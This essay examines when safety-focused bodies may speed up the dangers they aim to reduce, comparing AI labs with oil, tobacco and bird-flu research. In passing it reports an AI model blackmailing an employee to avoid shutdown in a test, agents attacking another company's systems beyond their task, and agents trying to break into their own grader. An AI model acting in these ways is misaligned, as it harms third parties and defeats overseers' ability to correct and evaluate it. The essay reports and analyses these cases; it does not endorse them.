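# When is it responsible for safety-focused organisations to accelerate the risks they aim to mitigate?

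## What does it mean to accelerate a risk one works to reduce?

A safety-focused organisation is a company, evaluator, research group, funder or other body whose stated purpose includes reducing a danger. Some of these organisations also accelerate the danger they work on, meaning they make it arrive sooner than it otherwise would, whether or not they intend to. Virologists who alter a pathogen to prepare for a pandemic face this problem, and so did the physicists who worked on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. The clearest case today is artificial intelligence (AI), where several of the companies building the most capable systems have long warned that such systems could do enormous harm.

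Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most discussed example. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" and concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. Outsiders are less patient with such admissions. When the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, voiced a similar worry about the pace of progress, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a headline from a satirical newspaper.

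The joke assumes that OpenAI could remove the danger by stopping, but whether any single company could do that is one of the main points in dispute. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. If so, a careful builder might lower the total risk even while bringing advanced AI closer. Yet Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, observed that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was already popular advice in AI safety circles, although most people there had dismissed or ignored capability restraint (slowing or halting the development of the most capable AI, especially by agreement or law). A company that grew out of those circles and builds such systems therefore needs a reason for departing from its own community's default.

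### Why the timing of the danger matters

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, and they have grown quickly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes models that went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. When capabilities run ahead of alignment, a system can very competently do something nobody wanted. Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability, so this problem tends to appear there first.

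An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how the two combine. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was small. He argues that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months one could seize control of the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. Amodei himself runs an AI company, and others in the field would put the date later or doubt the scenario altogether. He also lists dangers that don't require misalignment, such as people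 using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

AI now helps build its own successors, which shortens the time to respond. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in late 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

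The danger date is the date at which AI systems first become capable of causing a catastrophe. Protections against such systems have to be ready by then, including working alignment methods, security against model theft, and laws that someone will enforce. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay that criticises safety researchers for advancing capabilities, marks a similar date on a graph of AI progress as a "hard deadline" for solving alignment. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies reasoned in much the same way, writing that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone.

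Let *D* be the danger date and *P* the date when adequate protection is ready. The margin of safety is *D* − *P*, which is negative if the danger arrives first. If an organisation brings the danger forward by *d* weeks and protection forward by *p* weeks, the margin changes by *p* − *d*. Suppose a lab's new model brings the danger three weeks closer but lets researchers finish their protective work five weeks sooner. The margin then widens by two weeks. Speeding up protection by more than the danger is called differential acceleration. If the same model brought protection forward by only one week, the margin would shrink by two.

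This calculation is a simplification, because nobody knows either date and protection comes in degrees. Some weeks also matter more than others. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to exhibit the failures researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, losing a week in 2026 does far more harm than losing one in 2020, so two organisations that brought the danger date forward by the same amount may have done very different amounts of harm.

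### Four ways to accelerate

The most direct way to accelerate AI risk is to build more capable models. Anthropic did so in March 2024 with Claude 3, which it presented as the best available on a number of tests. In a forum discussion of the release, *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3* ("SOTA" stands for state of the art), one participant dismissed the claim as advertising and said that a slight advantage on selected measures, a year after OpenAI's GPT-4, was "hardly a major accelerant". Another replied that perception was in many ways more important. The first was describing how far a new model extends what AI can do, and the second how it affects rivals, who may believe they have fallen behind even when the technical advance is small. The sceptical participant also gave the usual defence of such releases, that Anthropic has to be a serious competitor for its safety practices to become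 a standard for others.

Safety research can also raise capabilities. The standard example of this spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards techniques for supervising much stronger systems. The method also made language models more pleasant to use and therefore easier to sell. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He generally expected safety research to contribute only a small part of total progress in capabilities, since few people do it and they are not trying to speed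 up that progress.

A demonstration can accelerate a risk without adding any capability, because it shows investors and competitors what is already possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that the effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in capabilities research. Other commenters attributed the excitement more to the free, convenient chat window than to any advance in the underlying model. If they are right, ChatGPT accelerated the risk almost entirely by demonstration. In that case, keeping the research secret would not have prevented the acceleration, but a quieter release might have.

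Funding or working for an AI developer can accelerate risk indirectly. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of AI safety work, for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he describes his new job as helping to design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. This would ordinarily be called alignment work, but a model with a better character is also a better product, and a respected hire makes it easier to recruit the next one. How much this accelerates the risk depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same thing anyway. The problem is sharper for funders, since a company can spend their money on chips as well as on safety researchers.

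Most real cases fall under more than one of these headings. ChatGPT combined a capable model, a training method from safety research and a very public demonstration, so people who agree that it sped up AI development still disagree about whose work was responsible.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen acceleration

Some people have wanted to accelerate capabilities. Some alignment researchers argue for drawing out the abilities of existing systems early to avoid an overhang, meaning unused potential in hardware or known methods that could later produce a sudden jump in capabilities. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that using up an overhang cannot be distinguished from discovering new capabilities faster. More often, an organisation foresees the acceleration and accepts it as a side effect of pursuing another goal, as Anthropic does when it tries to lead the field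 in order to influence it. Sometimes the effect surprises people. The reader who blamed ChatGPT for $10 billion of investment raised his estimate of its impact by half when the user figures came out, because he had not expected anything so large.

Whether a harm is intended or merely foreseen matters less here than it seems to, although moral philosophers often treat intended harm as worse. Nobody in these examples aims at a catastrophe, and a researcher who deliberately speeds up AI to shrink an overhang is trying to protect people. The danger date also moves just as far whether the acceleration is intended or only foreseen. But foresight does change the standard of care. It is fair to ask an organisation that expects to accelerate a danger for its estimate of the effect and its reasons for accepting it, and after RLHF and ChatGPT a lab would struggle to claim again that the effect was a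 surprise.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

Whether an organisation accelerates a risk is a factual question about its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if it acts and what would happen if it did not. Judging whether its actions make the world better overall requires counting the organisation's other effects too, including those of its safety research, its influence on rivals and the benefits of the technology. Whether it is permissible for the organisation to act this way depends on how strong the evidence has to be, what it owes to people who never agreed to bear the risk, and who gets to decide.

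Much of the argument about AI companies goes wrong by confusing one of these with another. In the comments on a post by Christiano, a critic of his work claimed that his contribution was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and negative if they would not have. Christiano rejected both claims. He argued that doing something sooner matters even when somebody else would have done it eventually, and that in most of science this is the main effect anything has. He also argued that if RLHF did speed up capabilities, that harm has to be weighed against its benefits, and the net effect could still be positive. The critic had treated an answer about acceleration as if it settled whether the world was better off.

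Defenders make the opposite mistake. They often say that an advance was coming soon regardless. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* pointed out that this is a claim that the harm is small, not a reason to advance capabilities for their own sake.

An action can also have good results without having been permissible. A lab that gambled with millions of lives on thin evidence would have acted wrongly even if it got lucky and left the world better off. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* is mostly about permission. It requires an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment, because money and prestige reward people for finding arguments in favour, and because one group can go ahead without the consent of the rest. That requirement would stand even if a particular release turned out well. Amodei, by contrast, makes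 a claim about results when he says that Anthropic set out to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. If that claim is true, it answers many of the company's critics, but it does not show that a private company was entitled to make that choice for everybody else. Nor would proof that Anthropic accelerated AI be enough to show that the world is worse for it.

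### From DeepMind to the calls for a slower pace

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they distrusted Google's position in the field. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, an unusually large language model for its time. Amodei and other OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of putting safety first. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the labs did not pause. That September Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards a lab must have before it builds or releases more capable models.

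In 2026, calls for a slower pace began to come from the labs. The employees' statement appeared in July. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Altman agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted the four biggest labs as supporters of slower development, although Outlook India reported that Google DeepMind was not endorsing a slowdown. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

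Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In a post on the same day, OpenAI asked for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Landymore noted that OpenAI also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in that post. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, the September appeals had led to no new laws by the start of December.

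## Are AI labs like oil and tobacco companies?

Companies that warn about a product but keep building it remind many people of older, disreputable industries. The blogger Scott Alexander drew the best-known comparison, with oil, in two versions. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander (2022) asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as members of one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would work on fossil fuel safety, and they would all go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety already worked like this, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing capabilities. He mainly wanted to know why people in the safety camp were so friendly with those building AI if they thought unaligned AI could end the world.

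A year later, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander (2023) criticised OpenAI's statement on how it would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level. He imagined ExxonMobil issuing a similar statement about climate change, saying that it had talked to the top environmentalists and would do everything they wanted once climate change started to be a real threat. A reader might be touched by this, and then wonder whether warming becomes a threat at any single moment, whether that moment is still ahead, and whether the company means to keep pumping oil until then. Alexander thought OpenAI's statement had the same flaw, because the company didn't apologise for what it had done or plan to stop doing it, and put off all the responsible behaviour to some indefinite point in the future.

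### When an analogy carries blame

Both comparisons are persuasive because most readers already blame oil companies. The comparisons justify blaming AI labs only if the labs share the features that make the oil companies' conduct wrong. Like oil companies, bakeries have shareholders, lorries and press offices, but those similarities are no reason to blame bakeries.

People object to oil and tobacco companies for roughly five reasons. Each barrel or packet does some harm. The companies make their money from the product that does the harm. They hide or dispute what they know about that harm. Their customers could meet their needs in another way, or do without. And the companies keep promising to reform later.

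Some of these features matter more than others. An oil company that had never hidden anything would still be warming the planet, so honesty would remove only part of the case against it. And even if the analogy failed because a lab had none of the five features, the lab could still be acting wrongly for other reasons, such as exposing people to a risk of death that they never accepted.

### Harm with each unit sold

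Cigarettes do more harm the more people smoke. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, a review of the evidence on carcinogens, reports that smoking 35 cigarettes a day made people 40 times as likely to die of lung cancer. The harm from global warming also grows steadily as temperatures rise. Alexander grants that AI looks different, because a chatbot that can't do anything terrible is safe however many people use it, and the danger begins only when some later system passes a certain level of ability. He wrote in 2023 that GPT-3 hadn't hurt anyone and that GPT-4 probably wouldn't. On this view, a company could sell harmless models for years and become careful shortly before the dangerous ones arrive. ExxonMobil can't justify waiting in the same way, because its product is already doing damage.

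Alexander replies with an argument he attributes to people very worried about AI, that harmless products still reduce the time available to prepare. Suppose that in 2023 alignment researchers expect superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, in 2043, which gives them twenty years to learn how to control it. If OpenAI then spends heavily on research, advances the field and brings the date forward to 2031, they have only eight years, even if the chatbots released along the way hurt nobody. Alexander took these dates from Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, although he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

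To make the oil comparison fit, he imagines that environmentalists are working on a plan that will have solar power ready in 2045, and ExxonMobil then invents a "super-oil" that will put every major city under water by 2031. In the notation used earlier, *D* is 2031 and *P* is 2045, so the danger arrives fourteen years before the protection. The people working on solar power would not be consoled by any statement from ExxonMobil, however nice.

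The super-oil case satisfies the rule, because super-oil is wrong for bringing the harm before the protective work is ready, and a lab may do the same. But the lab's blame then depends on how many years it removed and what those years would have achieved, whereas people can object to an ordinary oil company without knowing either. A falling forecast is weak evidence of how many years were removed, because forecasters would have moved their dates whether ChatGPT brought superintelligence closer or showed people that it was already closer than they had thought.

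It is just as hard to say what the lost years were worth. Super-oil does nothing for solar power, whereas OpenAI claimed that releasing weaker AI systems helps researchers and institutions prepare for stronger ones. Alexander also built longer arguments on OpenAI's behalf for using up time now to gain some later, based on races, computing power and public alarm, but he was sceptical of them. One alignment researcher told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

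The idea of a single threshold has also become less convincing since 2023. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its technology can do now. People have used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware, and cybersecurity researchers say that someone used it to steal Mexican government data. The Hugging Face attack did not require a criminal. Amodei also expects harm from ordinary, lawful use. In an interview reported in CBS News's *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

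So AI already does some harm, and does more as more people use it. That makes the labs only slightly more like tobacco companies, because normal use of cigarettes harms the smoker, while a shop that uses Claude to answer customers' questions may harm nobody. The serious complaint against the labs is still the one about time.

### Profit from the harm

Oil and tobacco companies make their money from products that do damage in ordinary use, whereas an AI lab would earn nothing from a catastrophe. According to CBS News, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses at the time of the interview, and around 300,000 businesses used Claude. Business customers don't want a model that deceives them or breaks into other companies' computers, so a lab has a commercial reason to prevent at least the failures these customers would notice.

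The lab does, however, profit from selling the same capabilities that make the catastrophe possible. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests each new version of Claude for the damage it could do, told CBS News that the abilities a model would need to help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that help make vaccines. A company that wants to sell help with vaccines therefore has to build something that could help with weapons, and then try to block that use. Blocking it is sometimes possible, whereas no additive will stop petrol from producing carbon dioxide when it burns.

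AI labs most resemble oil companies in that their products can harm people who don't benefit from them. A driver and an oil company both gain from a tank of petrol, while people in low-lying cities suffer some of the harm from its emissions. When a lab releases a stronger model, the company and its customers benefit, but any added risk of catastrophe falls on everyone, including people who have never used the product. The tobacco comparison is weaker here because smokers choose to buy cigarettes, although secondhand smoke also harms people who made no such choice.

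### Whether people could use something else

Much of the anger at oil companies stems from the belief that there are other sources of energy. The question of whether AI has a substitute came up in an exchange about why the safety camp and the labs get on so well, and the answer depends on what people want AI for.

In 2022, Alexander offered several explanations for why safety proponents had not turned against the labs. He noted that safety proponents had founded the leading labs, and that much of Anthropic's early money came from people who shared their worries. The labs also paid for good safety research and gave the researchers access to their latest models. He argued that shaming the labs would do the most damage to the companies that respond to it, and would let the companies just behind them take the lead. He found the argument for turning against the labs "pretty slim".

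*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, gives a less flattering explanation. It argues that the two camps mix because they want the same future. Both think humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for getting there. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align. Oil companies and environmentalists share no such goal. Some environmentalists want less economic activity altogether, while others want plenty of energy from sources such as sun, wind or uranium. A smaller number accept that fossil fuels will remain important and work on safer pipelines or carbon capture. Only this last group would be at home in a fossil fuel community, and the post likens AI safety researchers to them.

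This explains the friendliness but doesn't justify it. The two camps' agreement on AGI counts in its favour if they chose it after comparing it with the alternatives, but counts for much less if people who doubted the goal never joined either camp. The AI Impacts post called for more people to take the role of the solar and nuclear engineers, caring about progress while refusing to treat AGI as inevitable. Anyone who hopes for abundant energy, longer lives or an end to disease can ask whether it would be better to work on that problem directly than to build an AGI and ask it for the answer. The post argued that AGI was probably not the best route, but accepted that a reasonable person could disagree.

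Amodei would disagree. He has said that AI might help cure most cancers and prevent Alzheimer's disease, and he describes a "compressed 21st century" in which AI and the best scientists together make a century of medical progress in five or ten years. If he is right, researchers working without such systems are a poor substitute, because patients would die while those researchers took decades longer to make the same progress.

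Still, most people could give up further AI development more easily than oil. A country would lose much of its transport and some of its heating if it stopped burning oil tomorrow. If its labs stopped training larger models, it would keep its existing models and lose only improvements that nobody yet depends on. In this respect an AI lab has, if anything, a weaker excuse than an oil company, unless the promised cures are real and can't be achieved by other means.

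### Hiding the danger and advertising it

Tobacco is the better comparison for deceit. *This is not a pipe*, a short review article, recounts that the evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer had begun to reach the general public by 1953. In December of that year, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, they decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly. Scientists considered the link proven by 1954, at about the time the industry took up the slogan "more research is needed".

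The companies then paid seemingly independent bodies to maintain that doubt. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) describes how the Tobacco Industry Research Committee drew attention away from the harms of smoking from the 1950s onwards, and how the Center for Indoor Air Research misled the public about passive smoking from the 1980s. Litigation forced both to close in the late 1990s. A federal court later found the industry guilty of a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public". Legg and colleagues add that fossil-fuel companies, among others, have used the same strategies.

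Amodei made the comparison himself on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, warning that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid makers that hid the dangers they knew about. His own company, Anthropic, can't fairly be accused of keeping quiet. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he published a 38-page essay in January 2026 warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-scale damage. Fortune noted that Anthropic had announced shortly before the *60 Minutes* broadcast that it had thwarted a large-scale AI cyberattack.

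Anthropic has also published unflattering results about its own product. In one test, its researchers gave Claude control of an email account at an invented company. Claude learned from the emails that it was about to be shut down, and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. The equivalent for a 1950s cigarette company would have been to commission studies of smoking and cancer and send the results to newspapers.

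Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, thinks this openness serves the same purpose as the tobacco industry's denials. Cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI executives draw attention to enormous future harms. He finds no precedent for this, even in the nuclear industry, which always played down the risk of accidents.

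His evidence is mostly the timing of events. In March 2023 several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a law that threatened the companies' profits. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the executives' language about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

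This sequence shows that official attention moved and that the companies benefited, but not that they planned it. Kayser-Bril himself thinks they are more likely to have noticed the story's power and used it than to have met in secret. The warnings are much older than the AI Act. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI spoke about the dangers of AI when it started in 2015. People who said these things before they had a product to protect probably believed them. But a sincere warning can still crowd out other subjects, and Khlaaf's complaint about Anthropic's priorities holds whether or not anyone at the company is cynical.

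Another suspicion is that AI companies warn of danger because it helps them sell their products. Alexander relays the writer Brian Chau's theory that a company sounds boastful when it calls itself exciting and innovative, but can convey the same message and sound modest by saying its products might take over the world. Before the AI companies' stock market listings, the British politician Darren Jones said in a letter that the debate ranged from fears about the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" (quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, however, Gioino (2026) treats Amodei's constant talk of danger as a marketing mistake. Because commentators disagree about whether the warnings are good for business, it is hard to infer a motive from their commercial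 effect.

Tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous, and they also kept outsiders from learning what they knew. The labs look less open on this second point. CBS News pointed out in 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their models for safety. The public therefore largely depended on what the companies chose to check and report. City AM relayed a report that the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson responded that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. One missed test is far from a conspiracy to deceive, but a company can be frank about AI in general even when outsiders cannot examine a particular model before it goes on sale.

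### Reform put off

The imaginary ExxonMobil hides nothing, but it is at fault for promising to become responsible only later, at a time it chooses. Alexander thought such a promise would mean more if the company fixed the time in advance, for instance by legally binding itself to change course when warming passed 1.5 degrees Celsius. OpenAI's charter included a similar commitment to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

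Alexander called this a great start, then asked who would decide what the chances were, what counted as AGI and which rivals were careful enough. Such judgements are harder to check for AI than for the climate. Many independent bodies measure global temperature, so an oil company can't plausibly dispute all their results. A rival's odds of succeeding within two years can't be measured that way, and the company making the estimate would be the one that had to stop competing.

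He still welcomed OpenAI's statement as a commitment that outsiders could try to hold the company to. His reservations came partly from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had also published fine statements about doing good. Many people at FTX had been very nice to him, and he had concluded that niceness was poor evidence of trustworthiness.

By late 2026, when OpenAI paused training and Anthropic delayed its next model, the labs had gone further than the ExxonMobil in the analogy, which promised no immediate action. An oil company would be doing something similar if it shut its wells for six weeks after a bad spill. It would lose money but stay in the same business.

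Philip Morris International (PMI), one of the world's largest cigarette makers, did announce that it wanted to move away from cigarettes. In 2017 it launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose stated goal was to end smoking. PMI pledged $80 million a year for twelve years, according to the paper *Heated tobacco products*. The foundation promoted devices that heat tobacco without burning it as a less harmful alternative to smoking, and PMI was expanding its sales of one such device at the time.

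In January 2018, the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada said they would not work with the foundation because they regarded its money as tobacco money. *Public health round-up* reports that when the foundation proposed a collaboration to the World Health Organization, the director-general refused and urged governments to do the same.

Legg and colleagues followed the foundation for four years and collected more than 700 items, including tax returns, grant records and scientific papers. They compared these with a list of methods that industries have used to influence science in their favour, and found marked similarities. The pledge agreement made the funding conditional on research into less harmful products, and this excluded broader measures to reduce smoking. A 2020 revision changed the description of the foundation from "free from influence" by PMI to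 "free from improper influence". The papers it funded included every type of industry-friendly research on the list, such as work that attributed smoking to individual habits and omitted the companies' advertising. On one publishing platform, the foundation invited one of its grantees to review a paper it had funded. The review was wholly positive and mentioned no conflict of interest.

PMI ended the agreement in the autumn of 2023, about halfway through the twelve years. It had paid $17.5 million that July and added a final $122.5 million, according to *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a page on the industry-tracking website Tobacco Tactics. Another of the site's pages, *Philip Morris International ends funding commitment*, estimated that the last payment was enough to keep the foundation going at its existing rate until 2029. The foundation's new president, Clifford Douglas, presented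 the end of the agreement as a clean break, saying he had made PMI "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away" (Vaping Post, *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World unveils new name, logo and website*, 2024).

In May 2024 the foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. Expose Tobacco, a campaign group that has opposed the foundation throughout, reviewed its latest accounts in *Analysis of Global Action to End Smoking’s Tax Returns* (2025) and, unsurprisingly, called it "business as usual". But the foundation does still rely mostly on investments that it built with PMI's money, as Tobacco Tactics notes in *Global Action to End Smoking*.

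A safety-focused lab is in some ways like PMI and its foundation combined, because it sells a product and also funds much of the research into that product's dangers. Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects in late 2025, according to CBS News. Work on safeguards assumes that the company will keep building models, much as PMI's grants assumed that people would keep using nicotine.

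The results have been different so far, because Anthropic's researchers do publish findings that make its product look bad. But even the blackmail test came with good news for the company, since almost all the popular models from its rivals had also resorted to blackmail, and Claude stopped after Anthropic made changes. The better comparison with PMI's grants would be for people whose salaries depend on selling the next model to publish a finding that it should not go on sale at all.

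## What do pathogen research and the atomic bomb show?

Some virologists and atomic scientists took up dangerous work in order to protect people, and penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, do so for a living. All of them resemble a safety-focused AI lab more closely than Exxon does, because oil and cigarette companies never set out to protect anyone from their own products. As with oil, though, the comparison holds only if the labs share the features that matter. For protective work, these are mainly who judged the risk, whether the threat or rival was real, whether anyone could contain the work, who agreed to bear the danger and what would have ended the work.

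### The bird flu experiments

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Virologists feared that mutations would change that. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each produced a version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. The teams hoped their results would help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain in the wild before it caused a pandemic. Fouchier told a conference that a "stupid" experiment had worked, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

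This is a pure case of acceleration. Two laboratories now had a virus that might have taken decades to arise naturally, or might never have arisen at all.

The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government but cannot block publication. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the board first asked for the removal of details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed its position and voted unanimously in favour of publishing a revised version of one paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the other.

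That January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, then ended it after leading members of the group said that some countries now met the conditions for resuming. So the people who wanted to do the research decided both when to stop and when to resume, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses in 2026.

### Two estimates of the same risk

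*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the risk that a laboratory infection starts a pandemic. American laboratories at the second-highest level of containment had reported 4 accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models of influenza, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of setting off uncontrolled spread. Multiplying these rates gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year.

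To estimate the death toll, they multiplied a world population of 7 billion by the share that a flu pandemic infects (24% to 38%) and the death rate among the infected (1% to 60%). They reported 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, although the lower figure looks like an error, since their inputs give about 17 million. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for every year that one laboratory did this work. They added that the numbers could be too high, because these laboratories take extra precautions, or too low, because some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

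In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident reports but reached a very different estimate. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infection at less than 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He assumed that the airtight cabinets, training and other precautions at his own laboratory cut the risk at least tenfold, and he reduced it further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. For the ten people allowed into the laboratory, this gave less than one infection in a million years.

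He then estimated how often an infected worker would pass the virus on. He assumed that vaccinated and treated workers would shed a hundredth as much virus, that quarantine would reduce their contacts about a hundredfold, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread at most half as well in people. The result was less than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk "negligible", given that the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

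The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, and most of the gap comes from numbers that nobody had measured. Without the one 10-fold and two 100-fold reductions, Fouchier's estimate falls from 33 billion years to about 330,000. In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten arbitrary and argued that vaccines and drugs would reduce infectiousness five- to eightfold at best.

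Their most damaging objection was that accidents can happen outside the secure laboratory. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had taken dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was harmless. Good safety cabinets and vaccinated workers in that laboratory would not have protected anyone where the material ended up. An estimate that starts from the quality of the safeguards easily misses the ways people unknowingly bypass them.

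Lipsitch and Inglesby also noted that one of Fouchier's reassurances weakened his own case. He had said that a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. That would make the experiment less dangerous, but also less useful for identifying which wild strains threaten people. Fouchier replied that researchers can still learn how transmission works from an animal model, provided they check the results before applying them to humans. That is a reasonable justification for basic science, but a more modest one than preparing for the next pandemic.

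The benefits were also disputed. CDC experts said they had used mutations from the ferret work to judge the threat from another bird flu strain and to decide where to send teams. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether this had improved the decisions. They also insisted on comparing the experiments with other uses of the money, such as safer flu research or better surveillance, since these might also lead to unexpected discoveries. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, found a similar test in the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. It permits risk to human life only when the humanitarian benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method would achieve them. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, points out that the code covers experiments on human subjects, and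 that Lipsitch and his co-authors extend its reasoning to risky research in general. The extension seems fair, since a pandemic would expose people who had never enrolled in a study.

Fouchier argued that the next flu pandemic is far more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, because natural flu pandemics have come about once every 30 years. He is probably right, but the natural threat is a reason to do the experiments only to the extent that they help prevent it, and there was less evidence that they would help than for the rest of his argument.

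Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a stake in the outcome to run the risk assessment. Fouchier declared that he worked in the field, received public funding for it and was an inventor on a related patent. These interests don't make his figures wrong, but it is a bad arrangement when the person who wants to do the work also chooses three assumptions that together change the risk estimate a hundred-thousandfold.

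### From review to prohibition

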